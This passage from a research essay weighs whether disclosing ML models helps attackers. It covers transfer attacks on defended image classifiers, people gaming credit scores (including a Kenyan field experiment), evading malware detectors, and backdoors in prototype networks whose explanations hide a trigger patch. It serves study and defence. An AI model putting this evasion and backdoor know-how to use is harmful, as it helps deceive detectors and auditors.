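| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner has to announce whether the model is defended, defending it is the better option. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the target gets 36.41% of the images wrong.

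If the choice is secret, the owner can do slightly better by occasionally deploying an undefended model. An attacker who always plans for a defence would then cause only 34.84% errors on those occasions. But if the owner did this too often, the attacker would switch surrogates and cause 58.16%. Let q be the probability that the owner leaves the model undefended. The owner is safest when both surrogates work equally well:

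58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses. If the owner announces the choice, the error rate rises by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.41%.

On CIFAR-10, the owner's best response to the same attack is always to defend the model, because a defended model makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The attacker can work this out and plans for a defence, so the owner loses nothing by announcing it.

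The owner's small gain on ImageNet comes from unpredictability. An owner who secretly defends the model every time gains nothing against an attacker who expects a defence. But an owner who randomises could publish the policy of leaving the model undefended 21.5% of the time and still keep this gain, as long as nobody learned the outcome of each random choice.

#### Why the measured value is so small

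Knowing whether the target has a defence helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by at most 1.04 points. The averages given earlier, 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, cover only the combinations in which it helped. Over all nine attacks, the averages are 0.25 and 0.22.

When attackers can also choose which attack to use, the value falls to zero on CIFAR-10 and to 0.18 points on ImageNet, because they should nearly always plan for a defence. Their best strategy is to use VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate every time on CIFAR-10 and about 96% of the time on ImageNet.

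The increase from 2.5 to 8.1 points is much more striking, but it compares an attacker who knows about the defence with one who wrongly assumes there is none. An attacker who is unsure can guess whether there is a defence, and will usually guess right, so the 5.6-point difference does not measure the effect of disclosure.

Researchers who test defences have usually planned these attacks on undefended surrogate models. On CIFAR-10, the best such attack added 4.6 points to the error rate of defended models, while the best attack planned on a defended surrogate added 17.2. Many defences may therefore be weaker than their published results suggest.

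The games assume both sides know the error rates and choose sensibly. A less sophisticated attacker might expect most models to be undefended, and would gain a lot more from learning the truth. But an attacker who can submit two images could try one of each kind and wouldn't need to be told.

Hiding whether a model is defended seems to help its owner more when the model is undefended. On CIFAR-10, attackers who wrongly planned for a defence caused an average error rate of 25%, compared with 77% for those who correctly planned for none. But this secrecy offers little protection against an attacker who picks the right method. LGV, one of the nine attacks, retrains the surrogate before using it, which may remove the surrogate's defence. It made undefended models get 92% of the images wrong even when the attacker used a mid-ranking defended surrogate.

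## What happens when people know the scoring rule

A loan applicant wants one good decision and will change their behaviour only if that decision is worth the effort. Strategic classification, which Hardt and colleagues founded, models this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and each person then decides whether to change their features. Because the institution knows that people will respond, it can choose a rule that works well after they do.

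Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 20 and wants to lend to those whose honest score is at least 10. Applicants can raise their score without becoming better borrowers, at a cost of 1 per point, and the loan is worth 2 to them. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 10, everyone with an honest score above 8 will get in. If it publishes a cut-off of 12, only people with an honest score above 10 will find it worth reaching, so the lender makes no mistakes even though it has disclosed everything. However, applicants with honest scores between 10 and 12, who deserved the loan anyway, have to pay to inflate their scores.

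This relies on the lender knowing what a point costs, and on that cost being the same for everyone. Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a particular simple form. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard for costs in general, which means that no known fast method always solves it.

### How much people change, and when it matters

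Many decisions are a matter of degree, as when a better score may bring a bigger credit limit. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) study a model of such decisions in which the score is a weighted sum of features and each person's benefit equals their score. Changing a feature by an amount s costs ½cs², where c measures how hard that feature is to change. Small changes therefore cost little, and each further step costs more than the last.

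If a feature has weight w, changing it by s gains ws points. The person stops when the next step would cost as much as it gains, which happens at s = w/c. With several features, the full set of changes is

C⁻¹β,

where β is the list of weights and C is a matrix of costs. The matrix can also record that changing one feature makes another easier or harder to change. If it doesn't, each feature simply moves by its weight divided by its cost.

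If a rule has weights (3, 1) and the features have costs (1, 4), people raise the first feature by 3/1 = 3 and the second by 1/4 = 0.25. Their scores go up by 3 × 3 + 1 × 0.25 = 9.25 points. If the lender lowers the first weight to 1, the changes are 1 and 0.25, and scores rise by only 1.25 points. Cutting the first weight to a third removes 8 of the 9.25 points of inflation because a lower weight both reduces the incentive to change the feature and makes each change count for less.

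If everyone's score is inflated by 9.25 points, accuracy doesn't suffer, because the lender can subtract 9.25 from every score and recover its original predictions. In simulations reported in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) found that accuracy stayed the same however easy gaming became, as long as everyone was equally good at it. People still waste effort, though. In the example, each person puts effort equivalent to 4.625 points into changes that the lender then cancels out, and anyone too honest to join in ends up 9.25 points behind.

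Gaming becomes a problem for the lender when some applicants are better at it than others. If half the applicants make changes half as big as the average and the other half make changes one and a half times as big, their scores rise by 4.625 and 13.875 points. The lender can subtract the average rise of 9.25, but the less skilled gamers then look 4.625 points worse than they are, and the more skilled ones look 4.625 points better. The lender can't tell how much of a high score is due to skill at gaming rather than creditworthiness.

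A lender that expects this can choose its weights to account for it. The table assumes that 3 and 1 are the correct weights when nobody games, that the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that gaming ability is unrelated to either feature. Errors are given as root-mean-squares, a kind of average that counts large mistakes more heavily.

| Weights | Average inflation | Error if nobody games | Error if people game unequally |
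|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9.25 | 0 | 4.6 |
| (1.4, 0.8) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| (1, 1) | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Once people respond to the rule, the lender does best with weights of about (1.4, 0.8). This halves the weight on the feature that is easy to change and cuts the other by only a fifth. The new weights fit honest applicants less well, so they would be a poor choice if nobody gamed the rule.

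An ordinary statistical method finds the weights that best fit people's behaviour as recorded, while the "strategy-robust" estimator of Björkegren and colleagues finds the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. This can lower the weight on a feature that is easy to change, but it can also raise it if good borrowers find the feature easier to change than bad ones do, because gaming is then a sign of a good borrower.

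Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain it when it stops working, which can go badly wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, half the people found gaming ten times as hard as the others. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the gamed data moved the weight to a different feature, so people gamed that one, and the next retraining moved the weight back. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still alternating between two bad versions. The robust rule had a squared error of about 7. The researchers picked the simulation's numbers to show a case where gaming matters a lot, so the results show that retraining can fail but are little evidence of how often it does.

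### When changing the feature changes the person

So far, the example has assumed that applicants raise their features without becoming better borrowers. If they also became better borrowers, some of the 9.25-point gain would reflect real improvement. Suppose that raising the first feature by one unit makes a person 2 points more creditworthy, while the rule adds 3 points to their score. Of the 9 points they gain from that feature, 6 reflect real improvement and 3 do not. If the true effect were 3 points, all 9 would reflect real improvement, and a lender that kept the rule secret would forgo an increase in its customers' creditworthiness.

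The dispute about credit cards between Bambauer and Zarsky on one side and Cofone and Strandburg on the other depends on the size of this true effect, which is hard to measure. Records show that people who pay on time default less, but this may be because they are careful people, in which case teaching a careless person to pay one bill on time changes little. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove that anyone who designs a rule to encourage real improvement has to solve a causal inference problem. To be safe, an institution could use only features that are known to cause the outcome, as an exam rewards studying. But Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, note that this can make predictions less accurate, because it discards features that help predict the outcome without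 causing it.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested their method on people in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya decide on small loans by looking at how applicants use their phones, and one survey found that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Borrowers therefore have a reason to learn what lenders look for. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report of a con artist who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to decipher a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

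The researchers and the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone, such as how many calls they made and when. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid prizes. Every Wednesday it offered participants a new week-long challenge.

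The first stage was designed to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks, the app paid participants the same amount whatever they did. In others, it offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In a few challenges, participants instead lost money for each call or text.

The researchers estimate that a typical person offered one cent per text would send about 29 more texts in a week, but one offered one cent per call would make only about two more calls. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated quantities, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The response grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the model with quadratic costs predicts, although people reacted less to losing money than to earning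 it.

The participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and this difference makes gaming harmful. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-described tech skills accounted for little of this, since people who claimed advanced skills found it only 9% easier. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more from person to person, so a rule that relies on them produces noisier scores.

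#### Random disclosure

In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app "guessed" that they were, say, high earners. Other challenges paid them for seeming intelligent, married or sociable. The payment rose smoothly with the app's prediction, so participants could earn more by raising the prediction even a little.

The researchers randomised whether people faced a standard rule or the robust one. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. Both rules used at most three behaviours, so that people could read them on a small screen. For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule paid nearly as much for calls but cut the penalty on texts sent by almost three quarters. It also left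 out texts received and added a penalty for evening texts, which are harder to change.

The experiment also randomised how much participants were told. Some learned only what the app was meant to guess. Others saw the formula in plain language, along with sliders that showed what they would earn from any combination of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the formula for income later got a challenge about income with the formula hidden.

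The table shows the error in dollars, pooled across all the challenges. The error is how far the payments were from what participants would have received if the app had known the truth about them.

| | Expected if nobody games | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the error of the disclosed robust rule was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule, with a standard error of 4.2 points. This is the right comparison for an organisation that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is thinking of publishing a robust one in its place. Disclosing the robust rule raised its error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

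Participants who didn't know the rule still tried to seem rich or clever, but they were bad at it. Across all the challenges, only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among participants who saw the formula. This is direct evidence that knowing the rule helps people game it. Because the researchers changed what people knew but kept the rule and the prize the same, the study comes closer to measuring marginal leakage than most studies of attacks on models.

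#### How far the 23% can be trusted

The estimates differ between versions of the paper. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reported 23% for standard rules and about 8% for robust ones, and the 2023 version reported 17% and 6%. The 2026 appendix has the same four errors as the 2025 paper, so 23% and 9.3% are still the current estimates.

The appendix also contains a result that doesn't fit the finding that disclosure makes the standard rule less accurate. Some participants had already been paid in the first stage to change the same behaviours that a later rule used, so they may have had unusual practice at changing them. When the researchers left these people out, the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer increased the error. The figure for the secret rule is imprecise, with a standard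 error of $0.45 compared with $0.09 in the full sample, so this result makes the main finding less secure but doesn't overturn it. The 2025 paper describes the results without these participants as similar, which is true of the robust rule's advantage when both rules are public, but not of the harm from disclosure.

The choice of challenges probably raised the 23% figure. The researchers preferred to test outcomes for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming. For income alone, their main illustration, disclosing the standard rule raised the error by less than 4%. The difference between the disclosed standard and robust rules for income could easily have been due to chance.

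The model predicted an average error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, much higher than the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an actual error of $4.13. Since the method works by avoiding rules that people could game heavily, it can apparently be useful even when its estimate of the amount of gaming is wrong.

Even without gaming, phone use was also a weak guide to income and intelligence. It explained under 3% of the variation in either, which reduces the typical error by little more than 1% compared with guessing the average for everyone. A modest amount of gaming could therefore make the rule less accurate than guessing the average for these two outcomes. A lender with years of repayment records would start with a much more accurate rule.

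Two features of the design matter more than any of this, because they made the experiment a best case for secrecy. First, the researchers compared the app's guesses with characteristics recorded at the start, and making extra calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment measured only gaming and couldn't capture the kind of improvement that Cofone and Strandburg hope for. Second, each challenge lasted a week, so participants had little chance to work out a secret rule by trial and error or to hear about it from friends, as the man with the 30 SIM cards had.

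### Benefits in Colombia and televisions in Indonesia

The stakes were much higher in Colombia, where the government used a survey-based poverty score to decide which households could get social benefits. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, who found that officials manipulated the scores after the government disclosed the formula to them. The manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the country's health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also reported stories of people hiding their assets and of families borrowing and lending children.

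Camacho and Conover found evidence of manipulation in the distribution of scores. Far more households scored just inside the eligibility threshold than just outside it, and the appearance of this gap coincided with the release of the formula to local officials. Households that didn't know the formula couldn't have landed just inside the threshold so reliably.

This is strong evidence that disclosure can do expensive damage, but the government gave the formula to local officials, some of whom could win votes by handing out benefits. Camacho and Conover found that the jump was bigger where mayoral elections were more competitive. An applicant who learned the formula would have had to deceive an interviewer about their floor or furniture, while an official could just change the answers. The result might have been quite different if the government had explained each household's score to the household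 and kept the formula from the people filling in the forms.

An experiment in Indonesia suggests that ordinary applicants respond less. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census used to target benefits. People there reported 16% fewer televisions in a later survey, according to Björkegren and colleagues. Nobody had published a formula, so the question was their only hint. But Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), who ran the experiment, found that the effect faded with time and that actual television sales didn't change. People misreported televisions because it was easy, but didn't find it worthwhile to go without one. A government that could check the answers against shop records would have lost very little from the misreporting.

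### Whether hiding the rule makes it more accurate

In the Kenya experiment, secrecy made the rules more accurate. Theorists have asked when that should happen in general, and their results seem to contradict each other because they make different assumptions about people who aren't told the rule.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, define the price of transparency as the designer's loss when the rule is public divided by the loss when it is secret. In the public case, people respond to the rule and the designer has allowed for that. They assume that people can behave strategically only if the rule is transparent, so people give honest data when the rule is secret. Under that assumption, publishing the rule can't help the designer. The 9.3% from Kenya is an estimate of much the same ratio (1.093), except that the participants who didn't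 know the rule were free to guess.

#### When people guess wrong

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, studies people who don't know the rule and try to learn it from examples, such as the results of earlier applicants. It shows that a rule can make more errors when it is hidden than when it is public, and calls the extra error the "price of opacity".

For example, suppose the lender with the published cut-off of 12 hides it, and everyone guesses that it is 10. The lender chose 12 because it expected deserving applicants with scores from 10 to 12 to raise them. Applicants between 8 and 10 now work to raise their scores to 10, and the lender turns them down. Those between 10 and 12 think they have already passed, so they do nothing, and the lender turns them down too. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the lender wrongly refuses this second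 group, 10% of all applicants, whereas it made no mistakes when the cut-off was public.

Ghalme and colleagues show that, leaving aside a small allowance for estimation error, hiding the rule always makes it less accurate if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the error rate of the public rule. For example, if hiding the rule changes the result for 10% of people and the public rule gets 3% of people wrong, at most 3% can go from a wrong result to a right one. At least 7% must then go from right to wrong, so the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

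The theorem compares publishing a rule with keeping the same rule secret, and that rule was designed for people who know it. A lender that planned to keep its cut-off secret would set it at 10. If nobody games the secret rule, the lender makes no mistakes. If everyone guesses the cut-off, the applicants between 8 and 10 get in, and the lender is again wrong about 10% of people. So the theorem is a good reason not to harden a rule against gaming and then hide it, but it doesn't show that every secret rule would do better if it were public.

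The Kenya results don't show the effect. The robust rule was slightly more accurate when it was kept secret than when it was disclosed, even though the researchers had designed it for people who knew it. One reason may be that payments in the study rose smoothly with the score, so a participant who didn't respond to the rule lost a few cents. A loan applicant who falls short of a cut-off loses the entire loan.

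#### When the rule keeps changing

Other results concern a lender that decides on one applicant after another and corrects its rule after each mistake. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compare two versions in which the lender picks its rule at random each time. In one, applicants know the probabilities but have to respond before the draw. In the other, applicants see which rule was drawn and then respond.

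Hiding the draw can provably leave the lender worse off than revealing it. When applicants see only the probabilities, the lender's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can grow in proportion to the number of applicants. When they see the draw, some methods make the extra mistakes per applicant shrink towards zero.

To see part of the intuition, suppose a deserving applicant can present her finances in either of two ways, and the lender tosses a coin to decide which one it will accept. If she has to choose before the toss, she is refused half the time. If she sees the result first, she picks the accepted version and always gets the loan. An undeserving applicant who can manage only one version gets the loan half the time either way. Showing applicants the result therefore helps the lender, because the applicants it wants are the ones with more options.

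Tax offices should still keep their random audits unpredictable, as noted earlier, because an audit reveals the truth about whoever is picked, while a random rule only adds luck to the decision. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which an adversary chooses who applies next, and it assumes that people can change their features only in certain fixed ways.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see a lender's current rule and respond instead to an average of its past rules, in which older rules count for less. Hiding the rule can multiply the lender's mistakes by a factor that depends either on how long applicants' memories are or on how many different starting points can lead to the same faked application. The factor based on memory is 1/(1 − m), where m is how much each rule counts relative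 to the one that followed it. If m is 0.9, the lender can make ten times as many mistakes.

This is probably partly because applicants keep responding to rules the lender has already dropped. After a lender closes a loophole, it still receives applications designed for the old rule, and deserving applicants still try to meet criteria that have changed. Like those of Ahmadi and colleagues, these are worst-case results. They compare a changing secret rule with a changing public one, and applicants adapt in both cases. If applicants did not adapt when the rule was secret, as Akyol and colleagues assume, the penalty would disappear.

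#### When some people find out

A fixed rule is easier to keep accurate than a changing one, but also easier to discover. An outsider needed about thirty yes-or-no answers to recover the three-feature loan rule described earlier. Thirty applicants could collect the same information by each sharing one result on an online forum, if they chose their applications carefully. Fixed rules therefore tend not to stay secret, and a popular lender's rule tends to be discovered sooner than an obscure lender's.

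While knowledge of the rule is still spreading, the lender's errors can be larger than if everyone knew it. Under the earlier rule with weights (3, 1), if everyone is equally good at gaming but nobody knows the rule, there is no inflation. If everyone knows it, all scores rise by 9.25 points and the lender subtracts 9.25. But if only half the applicants know it, only their scores rise, and the lender subtracts the average increase of 4.625 from everyone. The applicants who know the rule then end up 4.625 points too high, and the others 4.625 points too low. Unequal gaming ability caused the same error before. Here, publishing the rule to the other half would remove it.

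Some social groups are likely to learn more about a scoring rule than others. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models applicants who learn about a hidden rule from friends who have already applied, so different groups form different ideas of it. The paper focuses on real improvement, and shows that a rule chosen to do the most good overall can leave some groups worse off than they started, because their members put effort into the wrong things. Someone with several relatives who have mortgages may already know quite well what a bank wants, while an official explanation may be the only source for someone whose friends have never had one.

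Publishing the scoring rule doesn't make people equally able to use it. The Kenyan participants all saw the same formula and the same sliders, but some were still twice as good at using them as others. Whether disclosure helps or hurts accuracy in a case like this depends on whether people differ more in what they know or in what they can do about it. The Kenya experiment measured the differences in ability, but its secret challenges lasted only a week, so there was no time for knowledge of the rule to spread.

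### Telling people part of the rule

The lender can also tell applicants something true but incomplete about its scoring rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. All applicants start with the same beliefs about which rules the lender might be using and how likely each is. The lender's statement eliminates some of those rules, and applicants then decide what to change.

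Revealing more about the cut-off can make the lender's decisions more accurate, even though it makes gaming easier. Suppose applicants think the cut-off is equally likely to be 12 or 14, when it is actually 12. A deserving applicant with a score of 10.5 would have to spend 1.5 to reach 12, which isn't worth it for an even chance of a loan worth 2. Reaching 14 would cost more than the loan is worth, so she does nothing and the lender refuses her. If the lender announces that the cut-off is below 13, she knows it is 12, spends the 1.5 and gets the loan. An undeserving applicant with a score of 9.5 would have to spend 2.5, more than the loan is worth, so he still doesn't try.

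With more possibilities, the lender can pick a statement that tells deserving applicants enough to act on but leaves undeserving ones unsure. This works best when the two groups need different facts. Honest applicants may need to know that the lender wants six months of bank statements, while a cheat would most like to know which deposit patterns the lender treats as suspicious.

But to work out the best statement, the lender must know what applicants believe and what each change would cost them. Even predicting how one applicant will respond is computationally intractable in general, although Cohen and colleagues found workable methods for linear rules and for some kinds of cost. The beliefs may be harder to find out than the costs. Björkegren and colleagues measured costs in Kenya by paying people to change their behaviour, and also asked 171 people how they thought Kenyans would respond.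 The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But in simulations where the rules were disclosed, rules based on these answers predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about equally well.

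## Whether interpretable models are weaker, and whether their explanations can be forged

Most of the attacks described so far worked better because the attacker had an explanation or a published rule. But a model that is easy to understand might also be easier to fool, even if its owner never explains it. The fair way to test this is to give attackers equal knowledge of a simple model and a more complicated one and compare how easily they fool each.

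### Few large weights or many even ones

A linear score is easiest to read when only a few features count. Suppose one lender uses the weights (3, 0, 0), so only the first feature matters, and another gives each of its three features a weight of 1.73. Drawn as arrows, the two lists have the same length, because 3 × 1.73² is about 9, which is 3², so neither lender has made its scores bigger just by scaling up its weights. The table shows how far a cheat can move each score.

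| What the cheat can do | Weights (3, 0, 0) | Weights (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) |
|---|---|---|
| Change any one feature by 1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Change all three features by 1 | 3 | 5.20 |
| Make changes with a straight-line length of 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the best way to cheat the second lender is to change each feature by 0.58, and 3 × 1.73 × 0.58 is about 3.

An applicant who can forge one document does better against the first lender, as long as the document concerns the first feature, while one who can exaggerate every figure a little does better against the second. If applicants can't fake the first feature, such as a repayment record held by another bank, the first lender is safer than the second against both kinds of applicant.

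*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) explains the theory behind this. Training usually penalizes large weights to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. An earlier theorem shows that, under mild conditions, training with each kind of penalty produces the same model as training against a particular kind of attacker.

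| What limits the attacker | Best penalty | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all the changes | On the largest weight | Even |
| The straight-line length of the changes | On the length of the list of weights | Somewhere in between |
| The largest change to any one feature | On the sum of the weights, ignoring signs | A few large ones, the rest zero |

In theory, then, a model with a few large weights is the right choice against an attacker who can change every feature only slightly, but not against one who can change a few features a lot.

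### Spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers and malware authors usually want to make few changes, because each one risks leaving the message unreadable or breaking the program. Demontis and colleagues therefore expected spam filters and malware detectors to be safer with evenly spread weights. They trained linear classifiers with different penalties on emails and PDF files, then attacked each one with full knowledge of its weights. The attacker could add or remove words in the emails but only add keywords to the PDFs, since removing them might break the file.

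The classifier with the most even weights held up best on both. A compromise that penalised both the largest weight and the sum of the weights was reasonably secure and used far fewer features. On an image of a handwritten 9, the even classifier did worse than the standard one when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly, but a single image is weak evidence.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017), by several of the same researchers, measured the difference on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin adds up a weight for each feature an app has, such as permission to send text messages. The study compared the standard version with one that capped the size of every weight, with both set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps. An attacker who knew the weights could cut the standard version's detection rate to 60% by changing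 two features of each malicious app, but had to change 15 to do the same to the capped version.

The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, though 15 is only seven and a half times two. The capped version did better because its largest weight was 0.5, compared with about 2.5 in the standard version, so the most damaging single change did a fifth as much harm. But it caught slightly less malware when nobody was attacking. Spreading the weights evenly also wouldn't stop an attacker who changed enough features to give malware almost the same features as harmless apps, because no choice of weights could then tell them apart.

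Both versions of Drebin are linear, so the experiment measures how much relying on a few features weakens a model, which isn't quite the same as how much being interpretable weakens it. In a model with three features, evenly spread weights are as easy to follow as uneven ones. But Drebin used 10,000 features in these tests, and a person can summarise a model that size only if a few features dominate.

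#### Even explanations as a sign of strength

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (Melis, Scalas and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of how capping makes a detector's explanations less readable, using an app that secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The ten most important features made up about 62% of the explanation for a more complicated, non-linear detector, but only about 34% for the capped linear detector, where all ten were almost equally important. A security analyst would learn much less about the capped detector from an explanation listing ten features, and an attacker would find it less useful too.

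Melis and colleagues then asked whether evenly spread explanations are associated with robustness more generally. They tested five detectors on two collections of Android apps, with an attacker who could add features but not remove them. For each malicious app, they compared how evenly the explanation was spread with how well the detector withstood the attack on that app. The correlation ranged from 0.47 to 0.89 on apps from 2010–2012 and from 0.18 to 0.88 on apps from 2014–2016, depending on the detector and explanation method.

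These figures use one of the paper's two measures of evenness. With the other, the correlation on the newer apps fell to 0.10 in the weakest case, a detector based on ridge regression. The paper's text describes all the results on those apps as significant at the 1% level, but its table lists most of the ridge results as significant only at the 10% level.

The figures also leave out the plain gradient, which wasn't useful here. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every app, so it can't show which apps are easier to disguise. For the non-linear detector on the newer apps, more even gradients were associated with *less* robustness. The explanations that worked counted only features the app had.

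This correlation doesn't prove that evenness makes a detector robust. An app with dozens of suspicious features may have both an evenly spread explanation and a high score that takes many changes to lower. But an owner choosing between detectors could still use the measure to spot fragile ones before an attacker does, and it takes much less computation than a full set of simulated attacks.

### Where readable models hold up better

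Attacks on image and sound models often spread changes too small to notice over the whole picture or recording. A model that relies on a few strong features has an advantage against these attacks.

Suppose a model can tell dogs from cats by one obvious feature, on which they differ by 2 points, and by 100 faint ones, on which they differ by 0.1 points each. Ordinary training will make the model use the faint features too, because they help. If an attacker then shifts every feature of a typical dog picture by 0.2 points toward cat, the picture is still 1.8 points from a typical cat on the obvious feature, but it has moved past the typical cat on every faint one. A model that relied heavily on the faint features would get the picture wrong.

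Adversarial training adds attacked examples like this one to the training data, so the model learns to ignore features that a tiny change can reverse. People can't see those features, so the ones that remain should be easier to recognise. This may be why robust image models tend to have more readable explanations. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Etmann and colleagues, which found that robust models have saliency maps that are easier for people to understand. These maps highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. The paper also cites work in which training a model to have readable gradients made it more robust. However, a clearer map doesn't let a person follow the model's whole calculation.

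#### An interpretable model of musical emotion

Hoedt and colleagues tested a model that is closer to being interpretable. It rates excerpts of film music on eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. The model uses a design called a concept bottleneck, in which it first rates each excerpt on seven musical qualities, including melodiousness and dissonance, and then calculates each emotion rating as a weighted sum of those seven ratings. A person can follow the second step, but a neural network still produces the seven ratings.

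The researchers compared the interpretable model with two black-box models that predict emotion from sound with no named features in between. One had the same layers as the interpretable model, to check that the layout alone didn't cause any difference in results. They also retested both black boxes after adversarial training. The attacker had full access to every model and made small changes to the input in the direction that most increased the error.

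The attack increased the interpretable model's error much less than that of either ordinary black box, and about as little as that of the adversarially trained ones. Hoedt and colleagues tested the first difference statistically but judged the similarity to adversarial training from a plot. Both approaches reduced agreement with human ratings by a similar amount when there was no attack. The correlation with those ratings was 0.67 for the interpretable model, 0.67 and 0.66 for the adversarially trained models, and 0.73 and 0.70 for the ordinary black boxes.

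The interpretable model had an important advantage in this comparison because it alone was trained on an extra 5,000 excerpts that musicians had rated. A black box trained on that much more data might also have become more robust. The test set had only about 36 excerpts. Judging by the statistics, the researchers appear to have counted each excerpt ten times, once for each time they retrained the models, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

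The attacked black boxes sometimes gave ratings far outside the scale of 0 to 1, so a service that limited its ratings to that range would have suffered less damage. Hoedt and colleagues point out that they tested only one interpretable model on one task.

None of these experiments shows that interpretable models are weaker in general. The clearest weakness is in short linear rules when someone can freely change a few features, and a lender can reduce it by choosing features that are hard for applicants to fake.

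### Models that only look interpretable

Short rules don't work well on photographs, so researchers have built neural networks that use examples as explanations. A prototype-based network stores fragments of training pictures, called prototypes, and classifies a new picture by comparing it with them. It might classify a bird as a waxwing and, as the explanation, show a stored picture of a waxwing's crest that resembles the bird's crest.

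In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took three bird classifiers and replaced every prototype, a stored fragment of a bird photograph, with the fragment of a car photograph that the network treated as most similar. They then adjusted each network. The best classifier still got 85.7% of birds right, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. The smallest fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the network matched a bird's eye with a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

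The network's measure of similarity evidently has little to do with what looks similar to people. Anyone would notice a headlight in an explanation of a bird, but few people would notice anything odd when Baniecki and Biecek used fragments of other bird species instead. With those fragments, the classifiers were right about 80–86% of the time. A convincing match is therefore poor evidence that the network reasons as a person would.

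They also planted backdoors in prototype-based networks for medical images. Like the poisoned malware detectors described earlier, these networks gave a wrong answer whenever the input contained a secret mark, here a small patch in one corner. In one version, the explanation stayed almost the same as for the unmarked image, so it didn't reveal the patch. In the other, the network produced a new explanation that supported the false diagnosis.

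On pictures of skin lesions, the most vulnerable network changed its diagnosis for 91% of marked pictures in the first version and 97% in the second. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by no more than 0.1 points. For the other networks, and for bone X-rays, the attack succeeded 75% to 96% of the time, and some networks lost as much as 6 points of accuracy. The disguise didn't always work, and some explanations pointed to the patch. But looking through the stored examples wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because none of them contained the patch.

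The attacker in these experiments controls the model or its training, which an ordinary outsider does not. The results show that an explanation built into a network can be as misleading as one added afterwards. Baniecki and Biecek didn't plant the same backdoors in comparable black boxes, so the results don't show whether prototype-based networks are easier to attack. They expect concept bottlenecks to resist better, because each concept has a name that people can check against the picture, but they didn't test this.

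This kind of trick doesn't work on the loan rule 3a + b + c. A forged explanation has to differ from what the model calculates. If the explanation is the entire rule, an applicant can check for a difference by redoing the sum and comparing the result with the decision.

### Hiding a biased rule from an auditor

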